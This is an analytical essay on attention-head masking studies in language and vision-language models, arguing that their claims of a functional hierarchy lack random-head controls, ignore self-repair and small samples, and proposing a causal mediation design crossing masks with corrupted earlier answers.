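| Model | Masked heads | Unaffected retrieval answers | Unaffected recall answers |
|---|---|---|---|
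| Llama 3.1 8B | Random | 84.71% | 83.84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Retrieval | 8.24% | 33.33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Recall | 75.29% | 38.38% |
| Qwen3-8B | Random | 75.29% | 53.54% |
| Qwen3-8B | Retrieval | 38.24% | 57.58% |
| Qwen3-8B | Recall | 71.18% | 30.30% |

In Qwen3-8B, masking each set of heads mainly damages that set's own function, which is good evidence that the labels capture a real difference. In Llama 3.1 8B, masking the retrieval heads changed slightly more recall answers than masking the recall heads did. (The order is reversed under COMET, a separate measure of text similarity.) So the retrieval heads in this model may do something more general than retrieval. If they do, masking them would make inference worse whether or not inference depends on retrieval, so damage to later steps would not be enough to show that it does.

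The researchers also tested complete questions. On 100 GSM8K problems, scored by exact answer, masking the calculation heads reduced accuracy from 82% to 38% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 64% to 34% in Llama 3.2 3B, even though the subquestion scores had suggested that the 3B model's calculation heads were less important than random ones. On 49 questions whose answers could be copied from a paragraph, masking the retrieval heads reduced both Llama models' accuracy to zero. These are large effects on a better measure, but this comparison has no random-head control.

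One model with its calculation heads masked gave the least common multiple of 27 and 4 as 100 instead of 108 while trying to solve a pair of equations. It could still copy the coefficients and write fluent algebra, as one would expect if the damage were specific to calculation. But in the vision-language study, a model with its semantic-understanding heads masked answered a question with "Your answer here", which it had probably copied from the answer template in the prompt. A model that did this throughout would score zero on any function, so a score of zero may mean that the model has stopped following instructions rather than lost one particular ability.

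Results for the vision-language models also vary a lot. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, masking the math heads left no math answers close to the originals, while masking random heads left 90% close. In the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the figures were 72.55% and 72.94%. The study reports 48 tests of whether functional and random heads differ, one for each function in each of six models, and describes nearly all of them as clearly significant. By my count, 36 of the published p-values are below the usual threshold of 0.05.

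 The other 12 include one at exactly 0.05 and several far above it.

On 200 questions from Clevr-Math, a set of arithmetic problems about pictures, masking the math heads reduced Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score from 94% to zero and InternVL3-8B's from 93% to 13%. But InternVL3-2B improved from 20% to 29%, and the two Gemma models, which started at only 14%, hardly changed. These results are much stronger evidence for functional heads in some models and functions than in others.

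### Self-repair

A small effect can also mean that the rest of the network has compensated for the masked heads. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "After Anna and Tom came home, Tom gave the keys to", where the right answer is the indirect object, "Anna". When they ablated the heads that normally supply the name, other heads, which they called backup heads, took over. They suspected that the cause was dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random during training.

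McGrath and colleagues found the same kind of behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of a whole attention layer and measured how much every other layer contributed to the logit of the model's preferred answer. In their examples, ablating attention layer 18 led layer 20 to contribute more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

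They also found that some late feedforward blocks, which normally reduce the logit of the preferred answer, reduced it less when an attention layer that supported the answer was missing. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

To measure self-repair, researchers compare two quantities. A head's direct effect is what its output adds to the correct token's logit if nothing else in the network changes, which is also what LOCOS estimates. The total effect is how much the logit really changes after ablation, once all the later components have responded. Rushing and Nanda define

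self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the network has compensated for three fifths of the head's direct contribution.

Using a million tokens of ordinary training text, they found self-repair of single heads in models of several sizes and families, mostly in later layers. The repair was usually incomplete, but for the same head it could range from almost none on one token to more than full compensation on another, where removing the head improved the prediction. A fixed correction, such as adding 70% to every measured effect, would therefore not recover a head's real importance.

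Rushing and Nanda estimate that perhaps 30% of the self-repair comes from the normalisation step alone. Before the model calculates logits, it divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new divisor S′ is smaller and everything left in the stream counts for more. For a head in the last layer of a model where no other component can respond,

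change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, less than half of the expected drop of 0.5, although no other head has compensated for the missing one. This kind of repair also multiplies the logits of wrong tokens by the same factor, so it cannot change which token ranks first. It therefore matters less in experiments that score written answers than in those that measure logits.

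Backups that restore the information itself matter most for the question of whether calculation uses the output of retrieval heads. If one head stops delivering the 80, another might deliver it to the same place. McGrath and colleagues measured effects on the final logits and say they cannot tell whether the compensating layers also replace information that later layers would have used. They suggest that experiments with several ablations at once could show whether this happens.

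Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, study how models recover from damaged input, which they call "a related but distinct problem". They trained small transformers without feedforward blocks to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, and then deleted or replaced some of the numbers. The models often still continued the sequences correctly, although they had been trained only on undamaged ones. In the larger model, which has ten layers of eight heads, ablating four, six or all eight heads in one layer changed accuracy little, on average across layers.

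This recovery evidently does not depend on the heads of any one layer, though an average could hide a layer that matters more than the rest. A number sequence is also highly redundant, since several undamaged terms are enough to work out the rule. The subquestion prompts in *Cognitive Mirrors* can contain the 80 twice, so two heads could get it from different places.

### Two interchangeable heads

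Suppose heads A and B both copy the 80 to the position where the model is about to write the discount. A feedforward block there calculates correctly if it receives at least one copy.

| Masked heads | Copies that arrive | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | $36 |
| A | 1 | $36 |
| B | 1 | $36 |
| A and B | 0 | Wrong |

Masking one head at a time would suggest that neither matters, but the calculation depends entirely on their combined output. The answers would be the same if B were a true backup that wrote nothing until A failed. In McGrath and colleagues' formula for this case, B adds 0 when A's output x equals the correct value u, and adds u otherwise. With u = 80, the total is 80 + 0 when A works and 0 + 80 when A's output is zero.

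The order of masking then determines which head appears important. If A is fifth in the ranking and B is fortieth, the curve does not move at K = 5 and drops at K = 40, so B seems to be the critical head; if they swap places, A does. Each step in a progressive curve shows the effect of masking one more head when all the higher-ranked ones are already masked. Averaging over both orders would split the credit equally between A and B. With 118 heads there are too many orders to try them all, but a researcher could average over a random sample.

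The ranking may also leave B out, since a joint classifier can give a low score to one of two heads that carry the same information. A true backup is even harder to find, because it writes nothing useful while A is working, so any score based on the intact model will miss it. Masking the whole list of retrieval heads would then remove A but leave B to supply the 80. If the calculation still worked, we could not conclude that it is independent of retrieval. One way to look for such heads is to score all the heads again while the first set is masked, add any newly active heads to the set, and repeat until no new ones appear.

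Large drops in performance can also mislead. Rushing and Nanda distinguish self-repair from "downstream breakage", in which later components perform worse after an ablation. A calculation head that never uses a retrieval head's output might still fail when a hundred other heads are masked, because the residual stream it reads is unlike anything it received in training.

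## Masking low-level heads and scoring later reasoning steps

To test whether high-order steps depend on low-level functions, Ma and colleagues masked the heads for one low-level function and scored the high-order steps that came later in the same question. If calculation depends on retrieval, masking the retrieval heads should worsen both the model's retrieval and its calculations.

### The newspaper question with retrieval heads masked

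The researchers mask the retrieval heads from the first subquestion to the last. They do not mask the calculation heads, except any that are also retrieval heads. The earlier answers in each prompt are the masked model's own.

Suppose the masked model confuses the two numbers in the question and gives the normal cost as $45, but gets the discount percentage right. The four steps might then go like this (the masked answers are invented):

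| Subquestion | Earlier answers in the prompt | Intact model | Masked model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Normal cost | None | $80 | $45 |
| 2. Discount percentage | $45 | 45% | 45% |
| 3. Discount in dollars | $45, 45% | $36 | $20.25 |
| 4. Discounted price | $45, 45%, $20.25 | $44 | $24.75 |

Only steps 3 and 4 count towards the calculation score. In this example, the masked model's arithmetic is correct, since 45% of $45 is $20.25. But both answers differ from the intact model's, so both would normally count as damage to calculation.

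The model could still avoid the later mistakes after making the one in step 1, because every prompt contains the main question with the right price. However, the prompt also includes the instruction "Stick to factual reasoning based on provided CoT" (chain of thought, meaning the earlier steps and their answers), which may make the model more likely to use the $45.

Ma and colleagues point out that the subquestions often form a graph, in which some steps depend on earlier ones and others could come in any order. In the newspaper question, the model could find the price and the percentage in either order, but the third step needs both, and the fourth needs the price and the discount in dollars. In other questions, a high-order step may follow a retrieval step without using its answer, and the published scores do not separate such steps from those that do use it.

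The scoring uses the same measures of word overlap and similarity as the single-step tests. The published drops are all measured from 100%, as they would be if the researchers compared each answer with the intact model's answer. In that case, a wrong answer that masking left unchanged would count as unaffected.

### Results in Llama 3.1 8B

Ma and colleagues report this test for one of their six models. These are the percentages of later answers that masking left unaffected:

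| Masked heads | Inference | Logical reasoning | Decision-making |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Knowledge recall | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Semantic understanding | 88.24% | 93.10% | 57.14% |
| Syntactic understanding | 76.92% | 100% | 100% |

Masking the retrieval heads also left a score of 0% on mathematical calculation, while masking the semantic-understanding heads left 66.67%. There is no score for calculation with the syntactic heads masked, perhaps because no suitable calculation step followed a syntactic one.

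Ma and colleagues conclude that the results provide "evidence for an emergent hierarchical organization in LLMs", with basic functions supporting advanced reasoning. Elsewhere in the paper they claim more strongly that lower-level heads "modulate" higher-level ones, and in their conference slides they state that retrieval and comprehension support inference and decision-making. The table fits the claim about retrieval much better than the one about comprehension. Masking the syntactic heads changed no logical reasoning or decision-making answers, and masking the semantic heads changed only about a tenth of the inference and logic answers.

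They also acknowledge that a head's function may vary with context or "reflect hierarchical compositions", and that their framework does not fully address this. They do not list the lack of a random-head control in this test as a limitation.

### The same test with images

*Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* repeats the test on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with some improvements. The researchers state explicitly that they put the model's own answers into later prompts. They score only steps that the intact model answered correctly. Another language model judges the new answers, so a correct answer in different words should still count. Each set of masked heads contains 10% of the model's heads.

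| Masked heads | Math reasoning | Decision-making | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision knowledge recall | 50.00% | 54.55% | 54.17% |
| Language knowledge recall | 16.67% | 56.25% | 65.22% |
| Language information extraction | 22.22% | 57.89% | 51.61% |
| Low-level vision | 27.27% | 72.73% | 59.09% |
| High-level vision | 33.96% | 64.29% | 53.95% |

Low-level vision here means recognising features such as colour and shape, and high-level vision means recognising objects and scenes.

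The researchers again conclude that the model has an emergent hierarchy. They single out the two kinds of recall heads, saying that masking them impairs later steps "particularly in decision making". The scores don't clearly show this. Masking the vision recall heads lowered decision-making slightly less than math and inference, and masking the language recall heads lowered math much more than decision-making. Decision-making scores are lowest in the two recall rows, but only two or three points below the information-extraction row.

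They are more cautious about the comparison with people, and do not claim that these models match human cognition completely. They also list as a limitation that they studied attention heads but not the feedforward blocks.

The results also varied more between sets of heads in Llama than in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. In Llama, masking two of the sets eliminated nearly all performance, while masking the other two had fairly little effect. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, masking any of the five sets impaired inference by a similar amount, leaving between 52% and 65% of the answers correct. If inference depended on some low-level functions more than others, the differences between these five sets would probably be larger.

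### Related experiments

A third study from an overlapping group of researchers could have repeated the test but did not. In *Attention in Space*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined how vision-language models reason about the positions of objects. They built CogVSR, a dataset of 1,142 questions and 3,759 subquestions. In one example, the model judges the statement that a dog in a picture is facing a horse. It first names the animals, then works out where the dog is and which way its head points (spatial perception), whether that direction is towards the horse (relational reasoning), and finally whether the statement is true (decision-making).

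The researchers masked each set of heads and scored only the function that set was labeled with, as in the single-step tests of the earlier studies. They did not mask the spatial-perception heads and score relational reasoning, although that would have been a natural test here. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a language model judged 80.04% of spatial-perception answers correct with random heads masked and 57.69% with the spatial-perception heads masked.

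Even this comparison may lack a real random-head control. In other tables of *Attention in Space*, the same model also scores 80.04% with no heads masked. Llama 3.2 11B (74.95%) and InternVL3-2B (61.37%) also have identical scores on this function with random heads masked and with none masked. Masking random heads would hardly ever leave the scores of three different models unchanged to the second decimal place, so the paper probably reports one set of numbers for both conditions.

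The researchers also masked the spatial-perception heads and tested the models on complete questions. On VSR, a set of true-or-false statements about pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 62.47% to 21.76% and Llama 3.2 11B from 65.82% to 17.94%. A model that had lost only spatial perception could still get about half the answers right by guessing. Scores near 20% suggest that the masked models often failed to give a usable answer or answered in a systematically wrong way. Either problem would be different from losing spatial perception alone.

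The opposite of masking is to strengthen low-level heads and see whether high-order performance improves. Ma and colleagues did a version of this. For each head, they took its average output on steps the model answered correctly and subtracted its average output on steps it got wrong. This gives a direction d, and they moved the head's output x along it:

x_new = x + α σ d

where σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along d, and α sets the strength of the push.

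When they pushed the semantic-understanding heads, scores on 100 GSM8K problems rose from 82 to 84 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 64 to 65 in Llama 3.2 3B and from 91 to 93 in Qwen3-4B, while Qwen3-8B stayed at 94. Pushing the calculation heads had about the same effect. Ma and colleagues say this shows that the functions work together. The result is consistent with the masking test, since strengthening a low-level function would help calculation if calculation depends on it. But the gains are only one or two problems, and the researchers do not report pushing random heads for comparison.

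### How many answers the scores rest on

Neither study reports the number of answers behind each score in the dependence test, but possible counts can be worked out from the percentages. A score of 57.14% fits four correct answers out of seven, 88.24% fits 15 out of 17, 93.10% fits 27 out of 29, and 76.92% fits 10 out of 13. The 66.67% for calculation could be two out of three.

These are inferences, since 57.14% would also fit 8 out of 14 or 12 out of 21. But the same method works well for the single-step tests in *Cognitive Mirrors*, whose scores fit 170 retrieval steps, 99 recall steps, 201 calculation steps, 57 inference steps, 64 logic steps and 22 decision steps. Adding about 70 steps for semantic and syntactic understanding brings the total to about 680. That is a fifth of the 3,402 subquestions, the share that *Cognitive Mirrors* set aside for testing. If the dependence test used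 the same steps, its decision-making scores are based on at most 22 answers.

If the 57.14% is four out of seven, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 90%. Seven answers are too few to tell whether masking the semantic-understanding heads ruins most later decisions or hardly affects them.

We can't infer the sample sizes from the zeros, because zero out of any number is 0%. But small samples are unlikely to explain the main contrast in the table. Masking the retrieval or recall heads left none of the inference, logic or decision-making answers unaffected, while masking the semantic heads left most of them unaffected. The samples behind the zeros would have to be tiny for this difference to arise by chance.

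The sample sizes make it harder to compare rows. The inference scores are consistent with 17 answers (or a multiple of 17) when the semantic heads are masked and 13 (or a multiple of 13) when the syntactic heads are masked. The smallest common multiple is 221, but the test set has only 57 inference steps, so the two rows seem to use different questions. That would make sense if the researchers scored only high-order steps that came after a step with the masked function. Some of the difference between rows could then come from the questions, perhaps because inference steps that follow retrieval steps are harder, or easier to disturb, than those that follow syntactic steps.

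The vision-language scores also fit small samples. From the top row to the bottom, the inference scores are consistent with samples of 24, 23, 31, 22 and 76 answers, and most of the math scores could come from about a dozen answers or fewer. The high-level vision row fits larger samples, since 33.96% matches 18 out of 53 for math and 53.95% matches 41 out of 76 for inference. With samples this small, the differences between the five inference scores are no larger than one would expect from chance.

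### What random heads would have done

The dependence test compares each score with 100%, but random masking also changes answers, and in a chain of steps the changes can accumulate. In Llama's single-step tests, random masking left about 85% of retrieval answers and 83% of calculation answers unaffected. The discount in the newspaper question depends on two retrieval steps and one calculation. If each step had to stay unaffected for the discount to come out right, and the steps failed independently, the proportion of unaffected discounts would be about

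0.85 × 0.85 × 0.83 ≈ 0.60

So random masking could spoil about 40% of such calculations. The real figure might be higher, because the 83% comes from masking only half as many heads, or lower, because the right numbers remain in the main question and a wrong earlier answer doesn't always spoil the next one. Either way, zero is far below the 60% or so that random masking might leave unspoiled, so a random-head control would probably reduce the effect of masking the retrieval heads without eliminating it.

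The vision-language study's single-step tests provide an approximate control. When the researchers masked a random 10% of the heads in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the model still answered 85% of inference steps, 66% of math steps and 63% of decision-making steps correctly. These numbers seem to cover only steps that the intact model got right, as in the dependence test. The decision-making scores in the dependence test ranged from 55% to 73%, which includes the 63% from random masking, so the low-level heads may matter no more for decisions than random heads do.

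This baseline is uncertain. In another of the study's tables, masking a random set of heads left 81% of decision-making answers correct, and compared with that figure, masking any of the five low-level sets would look harmful. The best evidence in the vision-language study is for the high-level vision heads. Masking them left 54% of inference answers and 34% of math answers correct, compared with 85% and 66% for random heads, and these scores come from the largest samples. A model plausibly needs to recognise objects before it can count them. Yet the researchers base their conclusion on the recall heads.

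The researchers score only the steps that the intact model got right, so that any drop can be attributed to the masking. But some of those steps may have been lucky guesses. In one of the study's tests, the intact Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered only about 30% of decision-making steps correctly. If most of those steps are multiple-choice questions with four options, guessing alone would give 25%. Any disturbance could change a guess, and since the selected answers all started out correct, a change can only lower the score. The masking would have caused the drop, as the researchers say, but the drop would not be evidence that the masked heads were involved in the decision.

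### Set size and the missing reverse test

Ma and colleagues do not state how many heads they masked in the dependence test. If they used the same sets as in most of their single-step tests, they masked 118 heads for retrieval, 105 for recall, 81 for syntactic understanding and 60 for semantic understanding. The two sets that did the most damage would then also be the two largest. With four sets, this would happen by chance one time in six, so it is not strong evidence that size explains the result. The two smaller sets also show no clear size effect, since masking the 81 syntactic heads did less damage to logic and decision-making than masking the 60 semantic heads, but more to inference.

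Still, the experiment doesn't rule out an effect of the number of heads masked. Masking the top 60 heads for every function would have made the sets equal in size. The vision-language study did use sets of equal size, and its rows differed much less. This would be expected if set size mattered in Llama, but the studies also used different models, questions and scoring.

To show that calculation depends on retrieval but not the reverse, researchers also need to mask the calculation heads and check that retrieval stays mostly intact. Neither study includes this test in its case for a hierarchy. The closest evidence is a single example in which a model could still copy the numbers from its equations after its calculation heads were masked, which is not enough to establish a pattern.

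The reverse test, masking calculation heads and scoring the retrieval steps, would not be entirely fair either. In the newspaper question, the model answers the retrieval steps before it calculates anything, so a wrong discount in step 3 can't affect the answer to step 1. Even if retrieval and calculation depended on each other equally inside the network, this order would make retrieval look more independent. A fairer comparison would give the model correct earlier answers in both tests, or include questions where it has to look something up after a calculation.

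The single-step tests compare two low-level functions, retrieval and recall, in both directions. In Llama, masking the retrieval heads damaged recall far more than masking the recall heads damaged retrieval. By the usual rule, recall depends on retrieval in this model and not the other way round. In Qwen3-8B, masking either set affected the other function about as much as masking random heads did.

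So an ordering found in one model may not hold in another. Ma and colleagues tested the effect on later steps only in Llama, so we do not know whether the zeros would appear in the other five models. Qwen3-8B would be particularly useful to test because its retrieval and recall heads have more separate effects.

### Damage outside the labelled function

The effect of Llama's retrieval heads on recall also raises a question about what these heads do. Masking them changed slightly more recall answers than masking the recall heads did, but the difference is probably not important, because the scores fit 33 and 38 unaffected answers out of 99, a gap that could easily arise by chance. By average COMET score, masking the recall heads had the larger effect on recall. The score was 56.93 with the recall heads masked and 72.05 with the retrieval heads masked, compared with 87.85 for random heads.

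On both measures, however, masking the retrieval heads damaged recall more than masking random heads did. A recall step such as "What is the formula to calculate the percentage of one number relative to another?" needs no facts from the text, but the model still has to read the subquestion and the instructions. If these heads help the model read any part of its prompt, then all eight functions depend on them in a fairly trivial sense, because each requires reading the question.

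The zeros for the retrieval heads would fit this explanation. Many of the questions in the dataset, such as the true-or-false claims from CREAK, offer only a few options. If masking had removed the facts but left the model able to process the question, the model could still have picked an option, and some of its picks would have matched the intact model's answers by chance. A score of zero therefore suggests a broader failure, unless the sample was very small. That failure cannot be complete, because a third of single-step recall answers were unaffected when the same heads were masked.

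The vision-language study has the opposite problem, in that two sets of heads seem to do little for their own function but still affect later steps. Masking the information-extraction heads in Qwen2.5-VL-3B did not make information extraction significantly worse than masking random heads did (p = 0.66). Yet only 22% of later math answers were correct, which would fit two out of nine. The vision recall heads did not have a significant effect on vision recall either (p = 0.43), but half of the later math answers and nearly half of the later inference answers were wrong. (The study lists two rows of p-values under this model's name, and these come from the row that fits its other results.)

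These results do not fit a simple chain of errors, in which masking causes a wrong answer in a low-level step and that answer makes the next step fail. With the information heads masked, about 63% of information-extraction answers were still correct. If later math steps failed only because of wrong extracted information, we would expect about the same share of them to be correct in questions with one extraction step, and a somewhat smaller share in questions with two. The 22% might be an accident of a small sample. These heads might also contribute to math in some way unrelated to extraction, or math might be easy to disturb. Random masking gives some support to the last possibility, since it left only 66% of math answers correct.

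The recall heads in Llama may be the most informative case in either study. With these heads masked, the model still gave 75% of its retrieval answers as before, so it could evidently read its prompt and answer in the required format. Yet all of its later inference, logic and decision-making answers were affected. This is better evidence of a specific dependence than the zeros for the retrieval heads, because a general inability to read the prompt cannot explain the result.

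It also raises a puzzle similar to the one about information extraction. Masking the recall heads left 38% of recall answers unaffected. If a later step went wrong only when the recall step before it had gone wrong, about 38% of later answers should have survived in questions with one recall step. The chance that none of 13 survived would then be about 0.2%. But some questions have two recall steps. For example, when asked what every person talks out of, the model has to recall the function of talking and the body part people use for it before it chooses "mouth". If both steps had to go right, and failed independently, only about 15% of later answers would survive, and the chance that none of 13 survived would be about one in eight.

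The researchers could settle this with data they probably already have, by separating the later steps that followed a correct recall answer from those that followed a wrong one. If the model also fails when the recalled fact in its prompt is correct, masking must be impairing the later step in some way other than by causing a recall error.

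## Three routes from a masked head to a wrong later answer

Masking a model's retrieval heads could lead to a wrong answer in the third step of the newspaper question, the discount in dollars, by three routes. In the first, written errors, the model writes the wrong price in step 1 and then calculates correctly from it. In the second, shared heads, the model has the right price in its prompt but fails to read it, because step 3 also uses the masked heads. In the third, general damage, the loss of 118 heads disrupts the model so much that it would do badly at almost any task.

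Sometimes the wrong answer itself suggests the route. Take the earlier example, where the prompt for step 3 contains the wrong price of $45 and the right discount of 45%:

| Answer to step 3 | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| $20.25 | The model read both earlier answers and calculated correctly from them |
| $36 | The model took the $80 from the main question and ignored the mistake |
| $31 | Step 3 itself failed, through shared heads or general damage |
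| "Your answer here" | The model copied the answer template, which suggests general damage |

The $20.25 answer would be especially informative, because the model would have found two numbers in its prompt and calculated with them while the retrieval heads were masked. The similarity scoring used by Ma and colleagues, though, would normally count both $20.25 and $31 as affected. The researchers could sort the answers they already have by the likely cause of the error. This would work less well for yes-or-no questions, which need a different experiment because a wrong "no" looks the same whatever caused it.

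### Total, direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis divides an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, and the part that does not. Here the cause is the mask, the mediator is the set of earlier answers in the prompt, and the outcome is the model's accuracy at the later step.

Let Y(mask, answers) be the percentage of later steps that the model gets right. The mask is on or off while the model does the later step. The earlier answers are either correct or corrupted, where "corrupted" means the answers that the masked model wrote. Then

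total effect = Y(off, correct) − Y(on, corrupted)

direct effect = Y(off, correct) − Y(on, correct)

indirect effect = Y(off, correct) − Y(off, corrupted)

The total effect is the drop when the mask is on at every step. The direct effect is the drop when the mask is on but the earlier answers are right, so written errors cannot contribute to it. The indirect effect is the drop when all the heads are working but the prompt contains the masked model's mistakes, so only written errors can cause it.

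The last two formulas come from *Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024), except that the cause here is a mask instead of a change to the question. For example, they changed "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" to ask about Neptune, and combined each version with the reasoning for the other.

### Crossing the mask with the earlier answers

To measure all three effects, a researcher needs to run the later step under four conditions, with the mask on or off and the earlier answers correct or corrupted. This takes little extra work, since the researcher can run the early steps with the intact and masked models, save both sets of answers, and give each set to each model for the later step.

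The table shows invented results for three imaginary models, each tested on the same 100 discount questions under all four conditions:

| Mask at the later step | Earlier answers | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Correct | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| On | Correct | 75% | 20% | 90% |
| Off | Corrupted | 35% | 85% | 90% |
| On | Corrupted | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The total effect is 95 − 10 = 85 points in every model. In model A, the direct effect is 20 points and the indirect effect is 60, so most of the effect comes from written errors. In model B, the direct effect is 75 points and the indirect effect is only 10, so the mask mainly impairs the later step itself.

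In model C, both effects are just 5 points. The other 75 appear only when the mask and the corrupted answers occur together. This could easily happen with the newspaper question, because the price is in two places. With the mask off, the model can ignore the wrong written answer and find the $80 in the main question. With the mask on, other heads may still manage to read a correct price from the earlier answers, which are closer to the end of the prompt. The model fails only when it loses both sources. The direct and indirect effects therefore don't always add up to the total, and the difference is called an interaction. (In model A it is 5 points.)

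The published tests in *Cognitive Mirrors* and *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* changed the mask and the earlier answers together, so they compare only the top and bottom rows. Without the two middle rows, the results cannot distinguish between models like A, B and C.

A researcher who runs the missing conditions has to choose which errors to put in the prompt. The masked model's own answers are best for explaining the published drops, because they contain the mistakes the model made along with any answers it got right. Replacing every price with a wrong one would instead measure how much the model relies on written answers in general. Paul and colleagues make a similar distinction, calling an effect "natural" when the model wrote its own reasoning and "controlled" when GPT-4 supplied it.

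In longer chains, one error can lead to others. By step 4 of the newspaper question, the prompt may contain both the wrong price of $45 and the $20.25 that followed from it. If the researcher corrects only the price, the $20.25 can still make the final answer wrong, and the direct effect will look too large. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) accounts for this by defining a necessary step in a way that lets the steps after the replaced one change in response.

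### Checking for general damage

The direct effect still combines shared heads with general damage, since either can cause an error in a step even when the earlier answers are right. The main check is to give the model the correct earlier answers again, but mask random heads from the same layers instead of the retrieval heads. Model B got only 20% of its answers right with the retrieval heads masked. If it got 90% right with random heads masked, 70 points of the drop would be specific to the retrieval heads. If it got 25% right, only 5 points would be.

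A second check is whether the masked model can still produce a usable answer. Ma and colleagues told the model to put its answer in square brackets after the label "answer", with no explanation and nothing after the closing bracket. A masked model could calculate $36 and still lose points for adding a comment or dropping the label, depending on how the researchers extracted answers. They could report how many answers had the right format, and how many were at least the right kind of answer, such as an amount of money for the discount. They could also measure how well the masked model predicts the next word in ordinary text, preferably counting only words that don't appear earlier in the passage, since a retrieval head might help predict repeated words by copying them.

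It would also help to test the masked model on a task that needs almost no retrieval, since a model always has to read its prompt. The question "What is 45% of 80?" contains the same numbers as the newspaper question and no other facts to search through. If the masked model answered it correctly but failed at step 3, it would probably have lost the ability to find the numbers in a longer text. If it failed at both, the heads might be involved in calculation or in reading any number at all. Comparing the results with those for the random heads would help show whether the damage was general.

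### How much models use what they have written

The size of the indirect effect depends on how much a model relies on its own earlier answers. Researchers have studied this reliance by editing the written reasoning of models with no heads masked, as in the rows with the mask off.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks. They inserted a mistake into one sentence of the model's reasoning, let the model write the rest, and checked whether its final answer changed. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the right answer is 7.2%. After the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67%.

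The answer changed about 52% of the time on AQuA's word problems but 7% of the time on easy science questions, averaged over the possible positions of the mistake. The researchers suggest that a model relies more on written reasoning when it can't solve the problem without it. On seven of the eight tasks, writing out the reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. This fits the same explanation, since a larger model can answer more questions directly.

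This matters for *Cognitive Mirrors* because its dataset mixes AQuA problems with common-sense questions. Written errors could easily explain much of the damage to calculation but little of the damage to decisions about familiar facts.

Paul and colleagues also found that models differed in how much they used written reasoning. On GSM8K, giving the model reasoning for a changed version of the problem lowered ChatGPT's accuracy by 56 points but GPT-4's by only 21. GPT-4 often treated the altered steps as mistakes and then wrote correct ones. The effect was also smaller for longer problems. In Llama 3 70B, it fell from about 67 points with two reasoning steps to 37.5 with six.

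Newer reasoning models can also recover from errors. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, edited the reasoning of nine such models at five points. Some edits were harmless rewordings, while others inserted random characters, false facts or faulty steps. The models still usually reached the right answer, though less reliably after early edits. They often wrote something like "wait" or "let me check" before correcting themselves, and some kinds of edit more than tripled the length of the reasoning.

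The researchers used only problems that all nine models had already solved, which probably made recovery easier. Still, the way these models recovered is relevant to the masking tests, because Ma and colleagues' prompt forbids explanations, so a model can't correct a wrong price in writing. It has to correct the error internally or carry it forward. Their format may therefore make written errors more harmful than in ordinary reasoning.

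Repetition in a model's written reasoning can also preserve its answer when one step is changed. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that changing or deleting a single step rarely had a meaningful effect. The paper attributes this to redundancy, because the model can recover the answer from other steps. Editing one step can therefore underestimate how much a model uses its written reasoning as a whole.

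*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) addresses this problem with a design much like the one above. It measures the effect of changing a step, both with the preceding steps intact and with small random changes to their numbers. In an experiment on heads, the mask would replace one of these two changes, but the reason for crossing them would be the same. A step may seem useless only because another source supplies the same information, as in model C.

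### Following an edited answer

An answer may change after an edit because the model used the edited step as intended, or because the edit disrupted its processing. Researchers can distinguish these cases by making edits that imply one particular new answer, as the $45 implies $20.25.

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models on four tasks. In one task, the model grades a chemistry answer by marking items on a list true or false, each worth a set number of points, and then adds up the score. If the researchers change an item from true to false, only one new total is correct. The other tasks involve checking claims, querying tables and tracing the values of variables in a program.

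One of their models was Llama 3.1 8B, the same model whose heads Ma and colleagues masked. Its final answer agreed with the edited steps in only 28% to 44% of cases, depending on the task. But even before any edit, its answer agreed with its own steps in just 20% to 51% of cases. It often made mistakes in the last step, so it did not necessarily ignore the edits when its answer disagreed with them. When the researchers had an external tool work out the final answer from the steps, most of the problem disappeared across the models.

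The largest model, Qwen3 235B, shows more clearly that a model can bypass its written steps. On the programming task, its answer matched its own trace 74% of the time but matched the edited trace only 17% of the time. Somov and colleagues suggest that strong models can work out the result directly from the program, which was still in the prompt. In *Cognitive Mirrors*, the main question also stays in the prompt at every step, so a model could similarly work from the question instead of its earlier steps.

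The models also tended to follow edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. This comparison may be partly unfair, because the researchers could correct only the cases that a model had got wrong, and those were probably harder. The result may therefore be less of a problem than it seems for the condition that gives the masked model correct earlier answers. Using the same questions in all four conditions avoids this difference in difficulty.

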